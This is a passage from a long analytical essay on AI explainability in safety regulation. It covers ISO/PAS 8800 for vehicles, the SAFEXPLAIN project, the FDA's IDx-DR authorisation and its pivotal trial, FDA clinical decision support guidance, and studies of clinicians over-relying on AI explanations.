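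All three methods failed in one case. The car was approaching a stop signal at low speed in an artificially bright image, and its planned path moved by about 32 metres. SHAP ranked the brightness eighth. The causal model identified the brightness when it used the researchers' labels, but when it had to infer a cause from the car's signals, it identified a symptom instead. The written reason did not change, but the researchers had selected the case partly because it did not.

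Investigators of a real crash don't start out knowing which disturbance occurred, so Priyadershi and colleagues tested whether a learned method could identify the disturbance from its later effects. The method was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% achieved by always guessing the most common disturbance. The causal model received the highest possible score for incident investigation, but on this evidence it could not identify the disturbance, which is the central task of that stage.

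### How strictly to read "causal"

The verdicts depend heavily on reading "causal" in Pearl's sense. Where ISO/PAS 8800 requires an analysis of causes and effects, Priyadershi and colleagues take it to require evidence about interventions and counterfactuals, and they accept that other readings would favour causal methods less. The specification lists causal Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to a graph of causes, and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. This gives their reading some support, but listing a technique does not oblige anyone to use it.

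The specification's language fits a looser reading of "causal model" better. ISO presents the model as a way to understand where functional insufficiencies come from and to derive safety requirements and risk reduction measures. Burton's causal model has a similar purpose. He takes it from an established engineering tradition in which a fault leads to an error and the error to a failure, and he fits it to familiar methods for analyzing how parts can fail. Engineers have long done this kind of analysis without Pearl's mathematics. ISO also explains that AI in vehicles is too varied, and changing too fast, for detailed requirements on processes or products, so it would be odd for the same document to implicitly require one particular branch of statistics.

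On the looser reading, engineers must still show a chain from the triggering condition to the hazard, because that criterion follows the clause closely. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that three other criteria go beyond the clause's wording: a numerical effect size, control for confounding, and the separation of root cause from symptom. Under this reading, a counterfactual explanation or a reasoned account with tests could therefore earn more points.

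Priyadershi and colleagues' check on single scores does not cover this possibility, because a different reading of "causal" would change several scores together. For the gap at each stage to fall below 30%, the best non-causal method's score would have to rise from 3 points to 6 at hazard identification, from 4 to 6 at incident investigation, and from 3 to 5 at data management. The verdict on data management depends less on the meaning of "causal" than on their assumption that a maker who must identify insufficiencies in its data must also identify which triggering conditions are too rare in it.

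The scoring also judges each method alone, whereas a safety case combines evidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) cites ISO/PAS 8800 to support the view that makers need a coherent argument as well as test results. The argument can supply the causal links that a ranking lacks. For the late braking, engineers could use SHAP to identify darkness and confidence as possible causes. They could then darken recorded scenes to measure the fall in confidence, and feed artificially low confidence scores to the planning software to measure the delay. The two experiments would give the safety case evidence for each step from darkness to late braking, although neither SHAP nor either experiment would meet the criterion alone.

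The looser reading of the specification seems right, but Pearl's distinction is still a good test of the evidence. Both of those experiments are interventions. If a maker offered only the SHAP ranking as evidence of what caused the late braking, it would have shown only which features are associated with the delay, and an assessor should reject that on either reading. Priyadershi and colleagues allow SHAP and similar methods a supporting role, for example in choosing what to investigate first.

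### SAFEXPLAIN: checking predictions while the car drives

The European project SAFEXPLAIN started in October 2022 and aims to make AI fit for safety-critical use in cars, trains and spacecraft. It builds explanation and checking into the system from the start, which HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* calls "explainability by design". Priyadershi and colleagues instead look for a method that can explain a finished system.

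The project's software adds information about whether to trust each prediction. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, an interim report to March 2024, describes three checks:

- Whether the input differs from the training data, for instance when a dog appears before a system trained only on people.
- Whether the model can give a reliable answer even though the input resembles its training data.
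- Whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if two objects overlap.

On the dark street, such a check might flag the image as unlike the training data, and the car could slow down before anyone had worked out the full chain of causes. The approach is therefore useful for monitoring while the car drives, a use for which Priyadershi and colleagues also score a causal method as unnecessary. The warning is much less useful to an investigator, because it may show where the trouble began but not why the detector missed a person or whether a new version would detect her.

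The project also varies the system's architecture according to how much depends on the AI. The network may only provide extra safety information, it may intervene in managing safety, or it may carry out the safety function itself. By March 2024 the partners had met nearly all their requirements so far and had moved their test cases to the computer they intended to use. According to CORDIS, outside experts had assessed their development process favourably. An assessor would need to know how often the checks catch a wrong prediction and how often they raise a false alarm, but the interim report gives neither figure.

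insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) described an early demonstration that was meant to support assisted braking in cars and to find anomalies in railway signalling or onboard diagnostics. A fuller car demonstrator followed in September 2025. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) runs in the driving simulator CARLA, where a learned component detects lanes and objects, and written rules combine the results, decide when to brake and issue collision warnings. A separate component watches for anomalies and poor perception, and a display shows detections, warnings and the state of the system.

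The demonstrator is therefore a hybrid design. A log of its detections and rule decisions could give an investigator a record like Uber's from the Tempe crash, but it too would lack the reason for a missed detection.

ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists two related technical reports that began in June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The revision could end the uncertainty over "causal" with a short definition and a worked example in which engineers trace one error from trigger to hazard. Guidance on how makers should test whether an explanation is correct would help assessors more, because in the NVIDIA trial even the method that produced the right type of output was often wrong.

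## IDx-DR: approval of a diagnosis made without a doctor

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves carmakers and assessors to argue over which explanations count as evidence. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already decided such a case and published its reasons. On 11 April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. The disease damages blood vessels in the retina and can cause blindness if it is not caught in time. IDx-DR was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

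Staff at a family doctor's practice take two photographs of each eye and send them to the company's server. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and advises referral to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and advises screening again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis. The main attraction is access to screening. Malvina Eydelman, then head of the FDA division for eye devices, says in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year.

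### Detectors for lesions, then a verdict

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the software's two algorithms. The first checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view of the photographs and indicates within seconds whether the operator should retake them. The second then looks for the signs by which doctors recognise the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits). Michael Abràmoff is an eye specialist and was a director, employee and shareholder of IDx, the company that made the software.

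Each type of lesion has its own detector. IDx trained and validated the detectors separately, using over a million small patches of retinal images in total. Most of the detectors are neural networks, but the microaneurysm detector uses an older image-analysis technique. Another learned model combines their outputs into one result for the patient.

IDx-DR resembles the hybrid design that applies logical rules to learned concepts, but its last stage is learned too, so nobody can look up a rule such as "refer if there are three haemorrhages". Training the detectors separately gives some protection against reasoning shortcuts, because IDx could check each detector against images in which experts had marked the lesion it detects.

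Abràmoff and colleagues call the design "physiologically plausible" because parts of the human visual cortex also specialise in particular kinds of object, while another region contributes to the overall judgement. This resemblance is weak evidence of safety because it doesn't show how often the software is wrong. They also make two better, practical arguments. The detectors overlap, so a disturbance that makes one fail may leave the others working. The lesions also look the same in patients of every ethnic group, which should reduce the risk of bias.

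Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018) tested the first of these arguments in *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*. They slightly changed a limited number of pixels in photographs of diseased eyes, then compared how lesion-based software and networks that go straight from image to diagnosis handled them. The changes misled the networks significantly more often than the lesion-based software. Lynch, Shah and colleagues (2017) had raised the same concern in *Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*.

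The experiment supports the claim about redundancy but has limited relevance to clinics. An adversarial image contains changes chosen to make a network fail, whereas the usual problems in a clinic are dust on the lens, blur and cataracts. If the researchers tuned the changes to the image-to-verdict networks, the lesion-based software also had an easier test. Several of the researchers worked for IDx or, like Abràmoff, had a stake in it. Shah and colleagues note that the two kinds of software had reportedly performed equally well at diagnosis on ordinary photographs.

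They also argue that the detectors' outputs explain the final result. An engineer can use these outputs to trace an error. In the pivotal trial, for example, the software raised more false alarms among people under 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that it mistook a shiny membrane, common in younger eyes, for exudates. An engineer can check this by looking at what the exudate detector marked, whereas with a single network they would first have to find out that exudates were involved. As with other learned concepts, though, the output does not show why the detector marked something as an exudate.

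### The pivotal trial

IDx paid for a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices across the United States between January and July 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept IDx from accessing it or the results until the end.

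After the software gave its result, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional photographs of each participant's eyes and a scan of the central retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's result, and the study used the majority grade. Participants had "more than mild" disease if they reached a set level on a standard severity scale or had macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

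Of the 892 people who completed all the procedures, 40 had no full grading from Wisconsin, and the software could not produce a result for another 33. Among the remaining 819, it caught 173 of the 198 people with disease and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without it and wrongly referred 65. The main analysis gave slightly different percentages because it adjusted for the deliberate recruitment of some high-risk patients:

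| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Level the test had to rule out | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased people caught) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of healthy people cleared) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Share of people with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | – | – |

Abràmoff and colleagues describe the trial as exceeding thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The sensitivity estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval extended down to 81.8%. The formal test only required showing that sensitivity was above 75%, which the trial did. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a Wisconsin grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

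Most of the cases the software missed were milder ones. It caught all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly averaged 33%, 34% or 73% sensitivity against the same severity scale. An imperfect program in a family doctor's office could therefore still find a great deal of disease, especially in people who would otherwise not be examined.

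An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten percentage points to the wider photographs used for the reference diagnosis, the inexperienced operators and a less selective group of patients. An assessor who had only studied the lesion detectors could not have worked out the size of this drop, because the readable design was the same in both tests.

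The trial provides less evidence on bias. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but small differences would have been hard to detect. Black participants made up 28% of the people analysed. If they made up the same share of the 198 people with disease, there were about 56 of them, and the margin of error for their sensitivity would be roughly nine percentage points either way. Black participants made up 47% of the people left out of the analysis. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the people analysed and those left out, although a simple test of the two percentages finds one (p ≈ 0.001). The difference may have a cause other than bias, such as more cataracts among the people left out. But even if lesions look the same in everyone, as claimed, the camera and the detectors may not find them equally well in everyone.

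### What persuaded the FDA

IDx applied through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no approved equivalent. The FDA's decision summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, supports the lesion-based design in one sentence, which says the software can analyse "specific disease features that are important to a retina specialist". The next sentence says IDx will make future improvements within "a consistent medically relevant framework", and the passage then covers how the company will control changes. The FDA therefore seems to have valued the design mainly as a way to keep later versions close to accepted medicine.

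In 2018, the FDA judged whether IDx-DR was safe without relying on explanations or the software's lesion detectors. Its table of risks lists false positives, false negatives and poor photographs. The remedies are clinical testing, software verification, hazard analysis, a protocol for changes, labelling, operator training and tests of whether staff can use the system. In weighing benefits against risks, the FDA cites the software's "high accuracy" and the slow progress of diabetic retinopathy, which means a later screening may catch a missed case.

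The authorisation also created a legal category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with special controls that later products in the category must meet. Makers must give the FDA a full technical description of the software, including its algorithms. They must also report accuracy with confidence intervals and measure how much results vary between users and cameras. No control requires an explanation of an individual diagnosis, and the same controls would apply to a network that went straight from image to diagnosis. EyeArt, a competing system, entered the category in 2020 after a trial that enrolled 942 people at 15 sites. Its maker did not have to show that the software based its diagnoses on lesions, as a doctor would.

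Even IDx-DR's users get little benefit from the readable stage. The software reports only a judgement on image quality and whether disease is present, so a family doctor cannot see which lesions led to a referral. DeepMind's retinal system, by contrast, lets clinicians inspect a map of the tissues.

This makes sense if the need for an explanation depends on who makes the decision. In *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) distinguish assistive systems, where the clinician decides and is liable, from autonomous ones, where the software decides and its creator is liable for its performance. They accept that an autonomous system may report a disease "without showing how the AI system arrived at the decision". On this view, the family doctor needs to know what to do next and how often the result is wrong,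 and a label can state both. Three of the authors, including Eydelman, worked at the FDA, but the article does not represent FDA policy.

The patient is in a weaker position. If the system wrongly refers her, she loses some time but gets an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. If it wrongly clears her, she has no reason to question the result, and an explanation that listed no lesions would probably only reassure her. More frequent screening protects a wrongly cleared patient better than an explanation does.

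IDx also tested repeatability, which Japan has questioned in end-to-end driving systems. Three operators with two cameras photographed 24 people ten times each. Of the 235 usable sets of photographs, 234 gave the same result as the same person's other sets. The test relied entirely on repeated measurement, so it would also work for an opaque network.

### New versions and new rules

The trial tested one locked version of the software, and the special controls require a protocol that identifies which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. IDx's protocol sets how large a change must be before the company has to notify the FDA and wait for clearance. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared an updated IDx-DR in June 2021 based on software checks and a usability study, with no new clinical data. The application relied on the 2018 trial for evidence of accuracy.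 Relying on that trial is reasonable for a new screen layout, but much less so if the company has retrained a detector.

By contrast, guidance that the FDA issued in August 2025 lets a maker release changes to a device without a new application if the FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes which changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. For example, a company might plan to retrain its haemorrhage detector for a second camera and commit to releasing the new version only if sensitivity on a fixed set of test images stays above a stated figure. According to MedTech Dive (2026), this was the only final guidance on AI that the FDA's device centre issued in 2025 after the change of administration.

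Separate detectors would help with such a plan, because engineers could test the retrained detector against marked haemorrhages first. They would still have to test the whole system afterwards, since its final stage learned to combine the old detector's outputs. Retraining can also have effects that nobody predicts from the data. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* calls this "training opacity" and notes that even the order of the training examples can affect the finished model. Lesion detectors reduce a different problem, "inference opacity", the difficulty of saying why a trained model gives a particular output.

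A broader FDA document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), has been a draft since January 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI devices and the contents of an application. *FDA releases draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says that makers should submit a description of the device, evidence of its performance and a plan for managing risks. The labelling should explain in clear language what the AI does, what its limits are and how to use it.

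These requests cover more of what users should know about the AI than the 2018 special controls for retinal software do. They still concern the product in general, so a maker could meet them with a good manual, without explaining any individual result. They are also only recommendations, as FDA guidance normally is, whereas the special controls are binding.

The FDA had not finalized the draft by October 2026. It had been on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began that month. Another top priority is draft guidance on generative AI, the subject of a discussion paper the FDA (2026) published in August. The paper would grade generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S.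 Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports both scales, neither of which measures how well anyone can understand the software. IDx-DR does not generate text or images, but it would rank high on these scales for independence and lower for seriousness of errors, because the disease usually progresses slowly.

Doctors and patients depend on what makers and regulators publish. The IDx-DR summary gives the participants' age, sex, race and ethnicity, the results with their confidence intervals, and the number of people left out. It does not mention neural networks or describe the images used to train the detectors. Readers need the journal article for those details.

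Many other devices have less published evidence than IDx-DR. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* identified 36 approved AI devices for eye images in Europe, Australia and the United States, and seven had no published evidence of their performance. The other 29 had 131 studies between them, of which 37% were independent of the manufacturer. Only about half of the datasets in those studies included the participants' age or sex, and 21% included their ethnicity. Only three of the 36 devices were approved in the United States, so these figures describe the international market better than they describe the FDA's own summaries. They still weaken the general claim that published trials can replace explanations, because a doctor cannot compare her patients with participants whose characteristics are not reported.

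### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London defended that claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good reason to, because they could observe that the drugs worked. London adds that medicine has a long record of treatments that were backed by a convincing theory but turned out to be useless or harmful. He concludes that regulators should demand careful evidence that a system is accurate for a specific use. Like McDermid and colleagues, he warns against preferring readable systems that are less accurate.

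IDx-DR fits this argument well, because the theory behind its lesion detectors was convincing and its laboratory result was excellent, but only the trial showed that its sensitivity in ordinary practices was 87%. The argument is weaker where nobody has run such a trial. Abramoff and colleagues cite a review of 81 clinical trials of AI, of which only nine were prospective (the researchers set up the test before collecting the data) and only six took place in a real clinical setting.

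The main objection to London is that a drug and a diagnostic program differ in what can change after the trial. Aspirin is the same molecule in every clinic, but a retinal program's results depend on the camera, the operator and the patients, and its maker may update it. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reports a comparison of seven screening algorithms in which only one matched human screeners. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021) describes a Kenyan study in which a forerunner of IDx-DR accepted photographs of 20 people that human graders considered too poor to judge, and found no diabetic eye disease in them.

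The share of referrals that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the patients, even if the software performs exactly as before. In the trial, 173 of 238 referrals were correct, or 73%, but the trial had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 87 correct referrals and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, so fewer than half of the referrals would be correct. A clinic can calculate this from the trial's figures and the local rate of disease, without an explanation of the software.

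The FDA addressed part of the problem by limiting the authorised use to conditions close to those of the trial. IDx-DR may analyse images from only one camera model, the Topcon NW400, and only for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The camera restriction is a good safeguard against the network responding to the equipment instead of the disease. It cannot prevent slower changes, such as lens wear or the ageing of a practice's patients.

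Monitoring after release could detect these changes. According to MedTech Dive, the 2025 draft covers such monitoring because models can become less accurate over time, but the special controls for retinal software do not require makers to keep measuring accuracy. Measuring it is also unusually hard for an autonomous system. When a doctor reads every image, disagreements between the doctor and the software expose errors. With IDx-DR, nobody looks at the photographs of patients it clears, so a missed case may be found only at a later examination, if at all.

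The lesion detectors could be useful here, even though the clinic never sees their outputs. IDx could record how often each detector fires and compare the rates between practices. If exudate findings doubled at one practice within a month while haemorrhages stayed level, engineers would have reason to inspect that practice's camera before many patients had received wrong results. The maker of a network that goes straight from image to verdict could watch only the overall referral rate, which also rises when a practice takes on sicker patients. To find out how many cases the software missed, either maker would still have to pay specialists to read a sample of the images it graded negative.

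## Decision support for doctors: reasons that can be reviewed

IDx-DR diagnoses without a doctor, and the FDA did not ask its maker to explain individual results. Much other medical software advises a clinician, who makes the decision. Under US law, such software is not a medical device if it meets three conditions and clinicians can also review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Its maker then needs no FDA authorisation and does not have to meet special controls like those for retinal software.

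The exemption makes sense only if clinicians who can see the reasons use them to reject bad advice. When researchers tested this with heat maps and with written reasons, clinicians often accepted wrong advice anyway.

### The conditions for an exemption

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the subject, sets out the four conditions. The software's intended purpose must:

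- not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
- be to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as practice guidelines;
- be to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
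- be to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software that reads X-rays or retinal photographs is always a device under the first condition, whatever explanation it provides, but a program that works from the radiologist's written report can qualify as a non-device. Software that advises patients cannot qualify, because the third condition covers only health professionals.

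To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers identify the input data and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected. The FDA adds that showing the doctor how the logic applied to that patient also helps. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the doctor has too little time for a review, so a sepsis alarm remains a device.

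One hypothetical product that the FDA says would meet the fourth condition lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease by comparing the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details with practice guidelines. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient matches the criteria for each option, and indicates whether expected information was missing from the record. A doctor who doubts an option can check it against the guideline.

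In one example that fails, the software suggests what to do after a woman's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's report. The decision is not urgent. The developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the doctor cannot tell which information the software considers, whether the developers tested it on independent data from similar patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

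The maker of the mammogram program could fix the first two problems by disclosing more. For the third, it could presumably add a feature ranking such as SHAP. The guidance does not require the maker to show that such a ranking is faithful to the model, so a misleading one might pass. The kidney program does not have this problem because it displays the same guideline criteria that it applies. Written rules therefore have a practical advantage under this law that they lack under the EU AI Act. A hybrid design might share this advantage, for example if a language model collected facts from the record and written rules turned them into options. The doctor could check each collected fact, but she would also have to notice any that the model had missed.

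### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

The FDA published its first final guidance on these conditions in September 2022. According to the National Law Review, that version added two factors to the third condition, namely whether the decision was urgent and whether the software gave a recommendation or a directive. Al-Faruque (2022), in *Legal expert*, reports that a lawyer called the guidance a "disaster" for industry and thought it contradicted the Act. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that the FDA had invented conditions with no clear basis in the statute and was holding back useful software.

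On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The main change, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), concerns software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Such software still fails the third condition and is still legally a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

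A program may now recommend one particular antibiotic without FDA oversight, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it stays under oversight. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble also stays under oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A corrected version of the guidance, dated 29 January, deleted a leftover reference to urgency from the discussion of the third condition. Urgency now matters mainly under the fourth condition, because it affects whether the doctor has time to review the reasons.

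When the software gives only one recommendation, the doctor has no alternatives to compare it with, so the reasons matter more. The maker also has to judge, at least at first, whether a case has only one appropriate answer.

### Heat maps and biased advice

The best-known test of whether explanations protect doctors from bad advice is a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Software that analyzes X-rays, as in this trial, could not qualify for the exemption, but the results bear directly on the assumption behind it. The researchers gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

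Each clinician was asked to assess two cases without AI, three with predictions from a sound model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
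|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost because of the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore does not rule out a useful benefit, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the difficulty is that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

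Heat maps may also point to the wrong place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. One group of radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and a second group marked the same images for comparison. All seven methods did worse overall than the second group. The best, Grad-CAM, overlapped with the reference about a quarter less than the second group's outlines did. In the July 2022 version, its hottest point also fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the second group chose.

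The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one image. The heat map's overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 out of 1, yet the map's hottest point landed on them only 35.7% of the time. A doctor who rejected every prediction with a misplaced heat map would have rejected many correct ones. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the networks or the heat-map methods caused the heat maps' errors.

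In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heat maps can warn of individual errors. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been valuable. The researchers measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest and compared this with the network's confidence.

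In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the hospital that supplied the training images, selecting by heat map gave slightly worse results than keeping every finding. Adding the heat-map measure to an error detector based on confidence brought no meaningful improvement at any site, and it made one network's detector worse in Hanoi. Concentrated maps tended to accompany correct findings in Hanoi, but the detector had learned a slight pattern in the opposite direction at the training hospital.

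This is strong evidence against using the position of a heat map as an automatic alarm. It is weaker evidence about doctors' use of heat maps, since no doctors took part in the test and a radiologist might notice something that the measure did not capture, such as a map centred on a tube. But a confidence figure is easier to display than a heat map and, on these results, more informative to the doctor.

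### Written reasons and citations

Large language models can give their reasons in sentences, and many work from text, so they are more likely to qualify for the exemption. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several kinds of written advice on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of these forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

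Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. The figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' belief that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those in the plainer format. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was wrong, compared with 90.8% when it was right.

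Some of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. The step-by-step format kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for advice quality, but lost it in one limited to cases where all formats were equally right or wrong.

When the ranked list's first diagnosis and the justification were both wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. The wrong answers came from partly different cases in each format, so the comparison between formats is rough. Even so, it casts doubt on the idea that a list of options protects doctors better than a single recommendation, and makes the FDA's 2026 change look less risky.

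Citations come closer to what the FDA has in mind, because the doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers, judged whether the sources supported them and gave their final answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

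CORA's wrong answers were more dangerous when their sources seemed to support them. When a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random. Physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to judge its sources supportive.

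Checking sources was still useful overall. CORA's answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supportive source, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. A doctor who treats a missing or irrelevant source as a warning will avoid many errors. She is more likely to miss an error when a real guideline appears to support the wrong answer, even though she has reviewed the basis for it as the Act intends.

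Other trials give mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Two reviews differ on how often explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four no significant change. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The imaging review may overstate the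 benefit of explanations. One of its positive results, a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, came from AI advice and heat maps together, so the advice alone might account for it.

The imaging review also reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Greater trust helps only when the advice is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. The link to time pressure supports the FDA's decision to exclude urgent uses.

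The FDA's guidance and Article 14 of the AI Act both mention automation bias, but the examples that pass under the FDA's guidance depend on clinicians having enough time and training to assess the sources. Training offers limited protection against this bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

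The guidance says that some developers may need to run usability tests to check whether they meet the fourth condition. A good test would include some wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors reject, with and without the reasons. Asking doctors if they like the explanations would be a worse test. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of sepsis treatment, found that doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether they followed the advice.

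### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. A bright patch over the lung might reflect the texture of the tissue, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. Doctors tend to assume that the network used the feature they would have looked for, and so become more confident without any additional evidence. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

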